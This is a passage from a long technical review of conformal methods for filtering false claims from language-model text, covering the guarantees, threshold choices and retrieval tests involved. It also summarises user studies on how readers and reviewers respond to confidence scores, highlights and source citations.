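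Long documents are harder to filter because the threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each one, and a document with more false claims is more likely to contain one with a high score. Suppose false claims get random scores between 0 and 1, and each true claim gets the best of four such scores, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. That is about as good as the resampling methods described earlier. With many labelled documents and a tolerated rate of 20%, the results would be:

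| False claims in each document | Threshold | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.97 | 12% |

A developer can keep more text by tolerating some errors in each document. Mohri and Hashimoto extended their proof to guarantee that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true, but found that this kept little extra text. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, allowed up to three false claims per biography. A stricter rule would have left little text because their scores were only weakly related to the truth.

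Another target is the average share of remaining claims that are false. This is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If a document has ten remaining claims and one is false, deleting five true ones raises the false share from 10% to 20%. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with the strictest threshold and loosen it until the average share on the labelled documents would exceed the target. They stop there even if a looser threshold would meet the target again. Their guarantee requires, among other things, that replacing one labelled document changes the result little. In medical question answering, the method kept more true claims than existing methods did.

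### Thresholds that vary by topic

The simplest way to get equal reliability across topics is to set a separate threshold for each topic, but this requires labelled documents for every topic. Cherian and colleagues instead fit one formula that calculates a threshold from features of the prompt.

The method sets the threshold by quantile regression. For a tolerated failure rate of 20%, the fit adds a penalty of 0.8 for every unit by which the threshold falls below a labelled document's V, and 0.2 for every unit by which it exceeds V. If the threshold is a single number, the total penalty is lowest at the 80th percentile of the V values. If the features include topic labels, the fit adjusts the threshold so that it succeeds on 80% of documents in each topic. The software also includes the new document in the fit by trying possible values for its unknown V. With a small random adjustment, the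 guarantee then holds exactly for every group the developer listed, even if the groups overlap. A guarantee for every possible prompt would require strong assumptions about the data.

Cherian and colleagues tested this on biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouped by how many people had viewed each subject's Wikipedia page. With one threshold for all subjects, reliability varied with the subject's popularity. The fitted thresholds removed most of this variation by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

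*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adapts the filtering to each prompt without topic labels. Each claim gets a score that measures its uncertainty. A small neural network uses a numerical summary of the prompt to predict how strict the threshold should be for similar prompts, with lower values being stricter. The method divides each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and deletes the claim if the result is above a threshold shared by all prompts. If the prediction is 0.2 for a hard prompt and 0.5 for an easy one, a claim with an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 1.5 for the hard prompt and 0.6 for the easy one. A threshold of 1 would delete the claim only from the answer to the hard prompt.

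The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the developer trains it on separate documents and the rescaled values remain exchangeable. The researchers tested two small models on eight topics with a target of 80%. The table gives the percentage of filtered documents without a false claim for four of those topics.

| Topic | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma-3 12B, one threshold | Gemma-3 12B, adaptive |
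|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86 | 81 | 86 | 80 |
| Movies | 84 | 79 | 88 | 80 |
| Landmarks | 73 | 79 | 80 | 79 |
| Artworks | 75 | 81 | 65 | 81 |

The adaptive method made reliability more even across the eight topics, reducing the average distance from the target from 3.6 to 0.9 points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. It hardly changed the amount of text lost. Both methods deleted more than 80% of the true claims, leaving an average of about four claims per document for Mistral and five for Gemma.

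### Reporting a different rate for each document

Cherian and colleagues also fix roughly how much text to keep and report the guarantee this allows, instead of fixing the guarantee and accepting the loss of text. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer. When they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims, the filter kept nearly all of the answer, with a stated 63% chance that it contained no errors.

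This percentage is a document score, designed to be calibrated within each group of similar prompts. On several thousand medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. However, the labels were weak because GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them by comparing its own claims with reference answers, many of which another language model had written.

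Better scores also let the filter keep more claims. At a fixed 90% target, filtering by how often claims appeared in resampled answers kept 24% of the claims on average. A weighted combination of four scores, with weights chosen to keep as much text as possible, kept 39%.

### Keeping a claim with the claims it rests on

Deleting one claim can leave another without support. If the Orwell biography included the claim that he lived for about two years after the novel appeared, and that claim scored 0.9, the filter would delete the wrong date but keep the false conclusion drawn from it.

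*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. A filtered text is coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. The paper calls the earlier standard "independent factuality", meaning that a person judges each claim on its own. The term does not refer to statistical independence.

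The software draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. At any threshold, it deletes the low-scoring claims, then every claim that depends on a deleted one. In the Orwell example, this would delete the conclusion along with the date. For each labelled document, the developer finds the point at which loosening the threshold would first leave an incoherent or false text. The threshold for new documents is again an order statistic of these values, so the same proof applies. The guarantee holds even with a poor graph if people label the filtered texts directly, but the software may delete more text.

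On mathematics problems solved by GPT-4, the method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. Filtering claims one by one missed the coherence targets. The researchers also gave the filtered solutions back to a GPT model to complete. Working from scratch, the model got 28% of the problems wrong. Its error rate fell to 10% when it started from the coherent partial solutions at the strictest setting, compared with 26% when claims had been filtered one by one.

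The method suits text with a clear logical order. When the researchers had GPT-4o draw graphs for biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained loops. GPT-4o also struggled with long solutions. A research report falls between a proof and a biography, so the method might work for its calculations and conclusions but not for its background facts.

### Choosing the tolerated rate afterwards

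The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the tolerated rate before seeing a document's scores. A user might set it at 10%, notice that the same claims would survive at 1%, and then treat the text as 99% reliable. Dhillon, González and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, explain that this is invalid because the user is choosing the rate to suit the scores, and a false claim sometimes scores high by luck.

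One proposed guarantee lets the user choose a tolerated error rate for each document. A document scores 0 if no false claim survives filtering, and 1 divided by its tolerated rate if one does. The average score must be at most 1. If the rate is always 20%, this is the ordinary guarantee that, on average, at most 20% of documents keep a false claim. If the user lowers the rate to 1% for some documents, an error in one of them counts as 100 instead of 5.

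Ordinary conformal filtering can fail this test badly. With nine labelled documents, the lowest rate at which a new document's highest-scoring false claim survives is equally likely to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. If the user chose that rate every time, the average ratio would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.9.

An e-score is a substitute for that lowest rate. If *s* is a claim's score and Vᵢ is the highest score of a false claim in labelled document *i*, counted as 0 if there is none, then:

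E-score = (s + Σ Vᵢ) / ((n + 1) × s)

The user can choose any rate, even after seeing the scores, and keep all claims with e-scores at or below it. In the example with nine documents, the values of V add up to 4.07, so a claim that scores 0.9 has an e-score of (0.9 + 4.07) / 9, or 0.55. The ordinary method would keep this claim at a rate of 10%. Converting the scores to odds first lowers the e-score to 0.26, which is still too high to keep the claim at a rate of 20%.

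This flexibility therefore means removing more text, at least with so few labelled documents. In tests on step-by-step mathematical solutions, e-scores kept the average ratio at or below 1, while the ordinary method's average ratio exceeded 1 unless it rejected everything. Both methods ranked the solutions equally well, but e-scores accepted fewer correct ones at the same maximum rate.

### Guarding against omissions

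Conformal filtering can also limit omissions. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to summaries made of sentences copied from a source. Software scores every source sentence for importance, and people or existing datasets identify the sentences a good summary must include.

For each labelled source, the developer records the lowest score of any essential sentence. With nine sources and a tolerated rate of 20%, the threshold is the second smallest of these scores, and the summary keeps every sentence that scores at or above it. When a new source's lowest essential score is ranked with the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It is above the threshold unless it is one of the two smallest, so the summary has an 80% chance of including every essential sentence. A weaker version guarantees only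 a chosen fraction of the essential sentences.

Keeping the whole source would satisfy this guarantee but be useless, so the method's drawback is extra length rather than lost text. The guarantee also covers only the copied sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues had a language model rewrite them into smoother prose, but nothing guarantees that the rewrite keeps every point. The method can't be applied directly to a chatbot answer that has no source text, because there is no fixed list of sentences to choose from.

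### Tests with retrieval and agents

Three studies from 2026 tested conformal filtering on systems that look up passages before they answer. They used mainly short questions and, with one exception, small or old models. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) gave models the right reference text for each prompt, so that failed searches wouldn't affect the results. At high targets, the filter still removed every claim from many answers. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring claims, and a small program that judged whether the reference implied each claim did at least as well with less than a hundredth of the computation.

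*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested systems that search up to three times, using earlier results to write new queries. Their October 2026 paper, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let an agent decide whether to keep searching. Both studies scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, repeatedly splitting them into 30 for setting the threshold and 30 for testing. The table shows results at a 95% target.

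| System | Questions | Empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, several searches | HotpotQA | 89% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several searches | Natural Questions | 90% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several searches | TriviaQA | 52% | 31% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agent | HotpotQA | 64% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agent | Natural Questions | 83% | 11% | 89% |
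| GPT-6 Luna, agent | TriviaQA | 49% | 43% | 96% |

The first study came close to its targets. Between 95.8% and 97.2% of filtered answers had no unsupported claims, up from 56% to 76% without filtering. But most of the answers that met this standard were empty. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the overall rate was 96.4%, of which 90.3 points came from empty answers. Only 9.7% of answers still had content, and they contributed the other 6.1 points, so only about 63% of them were fully supported. The reported figure of 72% is higher, probably because it is an average of the rates from separate splits, some of which had very few non-empty answers.

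The agent study gave more useful results. Without filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. With filtering at a 90% target, about half of the answers still had content, and 85% of those were fully supported. The small Llama 3.1 8B kept a similar amount of text, but each model checked its own claims, so the results can't show which model was more accurate.

Some of the loss at the 95% target comes from having only 30 labelled documents. The threshold is then the largest of the 30 values, so one high-scoring false claim can determine it. This threshold guarantees a success rate of 30/31, or 96.8%, which is stricter than the target. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 67% to 36%. With 39 labelled documents, the threshold would be the second largest value and would guarantee exactly 95%.

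These results don't cover new documents that differ from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues tested this case by setting thresholds on GPT-4's answers and applying them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with two other small models. A developer who replaces the model that writes the documents should therefore label documents from the new model before relying on the guarantee.

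The researchers also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible falsehoods written by a language model. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply. The proof still holds, because it covers only test answers that are exchangeable with the labelled ones, and the altered answers were not. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the labelled answers brought the share back to the target, but filtering then left many more answers empty, because the scores could not separate the planted claims from the true ones.

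## How readers respond to reliability scores

Even a well-calibrated score helps only if readers understand it and act on it. Researchers have used five measures of how readers respond, and a score can change one without changing the others.

Suppose the Orwell biography comes with a score of 90%. A reader may judge the text more accurate (perceived accuracy) and say they trust the chatbot more (stated trust). They may also look up fewer of its dates (checking) and repeat in an essay its incorrect claim that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* appeared in 1948 (reliance), which makes the essay wrong (correctness of the final decision). The last outcome usually matters most, but the first two are the easiest to measure because they need only a questionnaire.

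The largest experiment is in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) and *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested coloured marks on the phrases of an answer. The 2024 paper describes the first of the two experiments in the 2025 paper, so it isn't separate evidence. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared marking doubtful content with hiding it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations and sources. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced and tested a new interface for long answers with many doubtful passages.

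| Study | Perceived accuracy | Stated trust | Checking | Reliance | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Survey only | No | No |
| Do and colleagues | Before marks only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do and Geyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mei and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### What readers take a percentage to mean

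Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least once a week. The researchers showed them designs for a chatbot that answered a medical question and displayed its confidence, for example as "high" or "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the percentage meant.

Some participants took the chatbot's confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was right, and others how closely the answer matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

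These readings can lead to very different conclusions about a long document. The 40-claim report described earlier has an expected precision of 98% but only a 45% chance of having no errors. A reader who took 98% to be the chance that the report has no errors would check too little, and one who took 45% to be the expected share of correct claims would discard a good report. A sample of eight young people is enough to show that such confusion exists, but too small to show how common it is.

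The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly. About 95% verified some of the chatbot's answers but not all, 39 people verified none, and 14 verified all. The most common methods included searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level was among the least common.

The same people said they wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure. For health advice, 79% rated this as important, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people may want a warning to appear automatically but see little point in asking for one, or may not expect a chatbot to judge its own answers well.

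### An experiment with 5,151 adults

Warren and colleagues showed each participant one screenshot of a short chatbot answer. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct version and others a wrong one. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

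Most participants saw the answer with a factuality indicator: a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), a set of source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. A control group saw only the answer.

People who saw a low-confidence mark rated accuracy 3.62 on average on a five-point scale, while those who saw a high-confidence mark rated it 3.77. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even the lower average was above the midpoint of the scale.

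Whether the answer was right made almost the same difference. Across all participants, correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. People could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, so a reliable mark could have added a lot of information, but they gave the marks little weight.

The type of indicator mattered even less, explaining about 0.2% of the variation in perceived accuracy. No two types differed significantly on that measure after correction for multiple comparisons. Percentages produced the lowest trust, slightly but significantly below the plain confidence labels and the source icons. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages, so the format people prefer may not be the one they trust most.

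The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of indicator no longer affected trust, and participants trusted correct answers far more than wrong ones, by 1.9 standard deviations. This is unsurprising, since readers who know whether an answer is correct don't need a confidence mark. Outside an experiment, readers usually aren't told whether the answer is correct and may act on a first impression.

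Participants' trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points on average when they learned that an answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned it was right. The drop was larger after high-confidence marks than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident mistakes especially harshly, and that designers should therefore prefer cautious indicators. But the drop may have been larger partly because high-confidence marks had produced higher trust to begin with.

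Survey respondents had said that confidence information mattered most for health. Participants were more sceptical of medical answers overall, but the effect of a high- or low-confidence mark on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. There is therefore little support for the researchers' conclusion that the indicators had weaker effects on medical answers.

The setting probably made all the effects smaller than they would be in real use. Participants couldn't click on a source and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the mark. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore measures how much a mark changes people's opinions, but it can't show whether an accurate mark would help them judge answers better. Participants also didn't have to work out which of many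 claims a mark referred to, as readers of a long report would.

*Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of chatbot answers based on retrieved documents, also found that trust did not always match the quality of the answer. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

### Marking every phrase or only the doubtful ones

Do and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, next to a Wikipedia passage they were told to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer, then versions with marks. One coloured every phrase from red to green according to its factuality score, another coloured only phrases that scored below 0.5, and a third put a number beside each phrase. The second experiment used a medical question and a question about human resources.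 The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Number on every phrase | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |

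All three designs raised trust significantly in both experiments. Ease of checking changed significantly in only one of six comparisons, rising from 4.29 to 4.74 when every phrase was coloured. Participants liked that design best, but their trust ratings for it were not significantly higher than for the design that coloured only the doubtful phrases.

Do and colleagues found that exposing errors raised trust in the AI system, which is more useful when it flags its own mistakes. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) notes that designers expect marks for low confidence to lower trust in the information, which is a different measure. Do and colleagues also showed all participants the plain answer before telling them about the new feature, so the order may account for some of the increase.

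The researchers suggest that the marks helped calibrate trust. Participants who had rated the plain answer as inaccurate trusted the system more after seeing the marks, and those who had rated it as accurate trusted it less. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more typical one the next time. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer as accurate.

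Too many marks can make an answer seem harder to check. The researchers also tested designs that marked single terms instead of phrases. In the first experiment, the answer had 10 marked terms, and two of the three term-level designs made checking seem easier. In the second, the answers had 17 and 39 marked terms, and none of these designs helped. Putting a number on every term lowered the ease rating from 4.81 to 3.57. A research report with hundreds of claims would have far more marks than any of these answers.

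Do and colleagues (2024) also tested two ways of linking an answer to its source: numbered references and highlighting in the source text. Both raised trust, to 3.40 and 3.23, but lowered ease of checking from 4.29 to 3.81, and some participants felt overwhelmed. A company that measured only trust would have counted both designs as successes.

### Hiding doubtful content

Readers might do better if software removed doubtful claims instead of marking them. Do and Geyer tested this with 148 employees of their company. Participants imagined they were journalists and read four ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore dataset. The biographies averaged 34 claims, of which 43% were wrong. After each one, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct and could open a Wikipedia link to check.

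Each participant saw one of five designs. The figures below are averages, with trust and perceived correctness on five-point scales.

| Design | Stated trust | Perceived correctness | Opened the link | Judged the statement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 3.15 | 58% | 78% |
| Doubtful content highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 37% | 66% |
| Reliable content highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 60% | 78% |
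| Doubtful content removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 59% | 86% |
| Doubtful content made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 56% | 90% |

Removing doubtful content or making it vaguer significantly raised trust and perceived correctness compared with each of the other three designs. Participants also judged statements more accurately with these two designs than when the software highlighted doubtful content, but the improvement over the original text was not significant.

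The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the marks were based on human labels that served as the study's ground truth. Someone who rejected every statement that matched a highlighted passage and accepted the rest should have got nearly all of them right, but this group got only 66% right. They may have misunderstood the marks or paid little attention to them. They also opened the link less often than other groups, perhaps because they thought the marks made checking unnecessary, although the differences in link use could be due to chance.

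The test favoured hiding false facts, because participants could judge most statements by checking whether they appeared in the biography. When software removes all the false facts and nothing else, any statement still in the text is true, and a missing statement is probably false.

Real filters are much less precise. In the tests of conformal filtering on two small models described earlier, both methods deleted more than 80% of the true claims. Readers might not notice such a loss. When Do and Geyer removed content, participants rated the text somewhat less complete than the original (3.07 compared with 3.45), but the difference was not significant. Almost none of the participants had heard of the people in the biographies, so they couldn't tell what was missing.

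Do and Geyer propose letting readers see hidden content by moving the mouse over the text. An editor could then recover a true claim that a filter had removed, but readers who never check the hidden content would still miss it.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Factuality indicators can also give readers material to judge an answer's accuracy for themselves. Kim and colleagues had 308 American adults answer eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI system called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither, and every participant saw all four combinations.

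The next table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show how often participants would decide correctly if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 95% of the time.

| Answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right decisions, Theta 50% accurate | Right decisions, Theta 95% accurate |
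|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more helpful. Adding them to answers that had no explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by 6, although the increase was not clearly significant on its own.

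The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. In the experiment, people made the most correct decisions when shown only sources, but sources with an explanation would do better for any system that is right more than about 57% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would agree with a more accurate system at the same rates, which is doubtful because they might come to trust it more and agree more often.

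Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions. The comparison between designs is more informative because all the designs used the same questions.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect who they were or which questions they found suspicious. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which readers can't count on elsewhere.

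When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources made participants less likely to agree with it, but their reported confidence in their own answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. They were still wrong 68% of the time. A questionnaire alone would have recorded the rise in confidence but not the drop in agreement.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent and 83% when they were consistent. This suggests pointing out contradictions could help readers, but only three questions had inconsistent explanations, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

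### When warnings make readers reject correct content

A warning that makes readers doubt a whole document will lead them to reject some correct claims along with the false ones. Warren and colleagues cite a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also made them more likely to reject correct ones.

Making people more doubtful can also make them less likely to agree with correct answers. Kim and colleagues measured this effect, although they tested explanations rather than warnings. Among answers without sources, leaving out the explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points and with correct answers by 11. At these rates, leaving out explanations would improve decisions only if Theta were wrong more than 70% of the time.

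The balance between rejecting false claims and rejecting true ones depends on how many claims are false. In a hypothetical example, a reader would normally accept all 100 claims in a document, and a warning makes them reject 30% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| False claims in the document | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
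| 2 | 0.6 | 9.8 |

A reliability warning does more good than harm on a document as inaccurate as the biographies in *Hide or Highlight*. When only two claims are false, the warning does more good than harm only if accepting a false claim is more than 16 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That may be the case for drug doses but not for most background facts.

The loss is much smaller if readers respond to a warning by checking the claim instead of rejecting it, because they spend a few minutes but keep the true claim. Do and Geyer found no sign, however, that highlighting doubtful content made people check more.

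The experiment was too small to measure the trade-off well. The designs did not differ significantly in how often people rejected true statements, but each group had only about 30 people, who judged four statements each. If half of the statements were true, each group made about 60 judgments of true statements. Reliably detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 70% would take about 300 such judgments per group.

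The wording of a warning may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied chatbots that express uncertainty in their answers. According to Do and Geyer's summary, users overrelied on the chatbot less and made better judgments when it used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…". Such a hedge applies to one answer and would be harder to use in a report with 40 claims, where a single hedge at the top wouldn't show which claims to doubt and 40 separate hedges would be tiring to read.

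### Managing many signals in a long answer

Mei and colleagues designed U-Lens for readers who can't check everything. It highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations between statements, and ranks them in a side panel. For each one, a card explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

One study compared U-Lens with a simpler design that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both designs displayed long answers written by the small model Qwen3-8B. Eighteen people used each design once, with a different answer each time. They imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate, and they could check only five items per answer.

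| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Accuracy of judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in accuracy. Both designs used the same scoring program to estimate sentence support, so much of the benefit probably came from how U-Lens presented its information. The study can't show which change helped, because U-Lens changed the size of the marked items, their order and the explanations at once.

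With U-Lens, nearly all the checks went to items that contained errors, but participants still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked. Readers may need better evidence for judging doubtful claims as much as they need better help finding them.

The number of wasted checks also depends on the error rate. The researchers left out answers that were almost flawless or full of errors. In a report where only 2% of claims are false, even a good ranking would lead readers to check many true claims.

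### Trust in unmarked text

When software marks some claims as doubtful, readers may assume that the rest are safe. Several people in the U-Lens study described doing this. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted reading the unmarked text less carefully. But a third spent extra time looking for problems the software had missed.

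Some of this extra trust is deserved, but a reader who treats unmarked text as verified can be badly misled when a document has many errors. In a report with a 2% error rate, only 0.4% of the claims left unmarked by the earlier checker (80% sensitivity and 95% specificity) would be false. In the biographies that Do and Geyer used, where 43% of the facts were wrong, the same checker would miss about three errors per biography, and about one unmarked fact in seven would be false.

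The design of a display can hide differences between scores. When Do and colleagues coloured only phrases that scored below 0.5, a phrase that scored 0.55 looked the same as one that scored 0.99. Colouring every phrase keeps that difference visible but puts more colour on the page.

Marks meant to show support can create false confidence too. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights facts from the question and the parts of its answer that use them. The paper acknowledges that these highlights may fool people into accepting wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the researchers had another model rate each highlight. It gave high confidence to 79.2% of highlights in correct answers and 73.0% in wrong ones, so most highlights in wrong answers would still look reassuring.

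None of these studies directly measured whether marks raise belief in unmarked errors. Do and Geyer couldn't measure this because their software marked every false fact. A direct test would give one group a text with only some errors marked and a second group the same text with no marks, then compare how often each group accepted the errors left unmarked in both versions. The U-Lens interviews give good reason to run this test, but 18 people's accounts can't show the size of the effect.

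### One score or marks on claims

A company could show readers one score for a long document, marks on its claims, or both. Few experiments appear to compare these options, and none of the studies described above did. Warren and colleagues tested confidence marks for a whole answer, but the answers were only a few lines long. Do and Geyer used longer texts but no overall score, and Mei and colleagues compared two ways of marking parts of a text.

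Do and colleagues considered testing a score for the whole response but decided against it, citing earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which users found such scores hard to interpret and unhelpful for spotting errors. This finding is a good reason not to rely on an overall score for editing, but it is less relevant to a reader who only wants to know whether a report is worth using, or which of two reports to read.

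Showing an overall score together with marks on individual claims could also make readers less likely to mistake "98% of claims supported" for a 98% chance that the document is free of errors. No experiment described here tested this.

To test it, researchers could give four groups the same long documents with an overall score, marks, both or neither. The scores and marks would have to come from real software that makes mistakes, because perfect marks would leave no unmarked errors to study. Participants would then judge a mix of true and false claims, some of them marked. Each group would need more than the 300 or so judgments mentioned above for each kind of claim, because judgments by the same person or about the same document are not independent.

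## How reviewers use scores to decide what to check

Unlike a reader, a reviewer has to approve a document, correct it or send it back, so researchers can measure what reviewers catch by looking at their edits, without asking how much they trust the document.

### What reviewers miss without a score

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four, although 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

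The doctors saw no score, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. As a baseline, the doctors caught about one in three faulty drafts, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

Wrong advice from software can make experts less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A false "reliable" label on a document might mislead reviewers in the same way, but the experiment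 didn't test this.

### PaperTrail

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing researchers evidence for each claim makes them more careful. Its interface splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into claims and matches the two sets. Each relevant claim from the papers appears on a card, which is teal if the answer includes the claim and red if it omits it. A bar shows the share of these claims that the answer covers. The bar rates the whole answer, but only for completeness, so an answer with a full bar can still contain false claims.

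Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each used PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other. In the first task, they edited an AI draft of about 300 words comparing four papers on Mars exploration. In the second, they edited a draft defending one of those papers against likely criticism. The experimenters advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task.

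Reliance was the similarity between the draft and the edited version, after removing common words such as "the":

Reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version)

If someone replaced 50 words in a 200-word draft, reliance would be 0.75.

| Average | Citations | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
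| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

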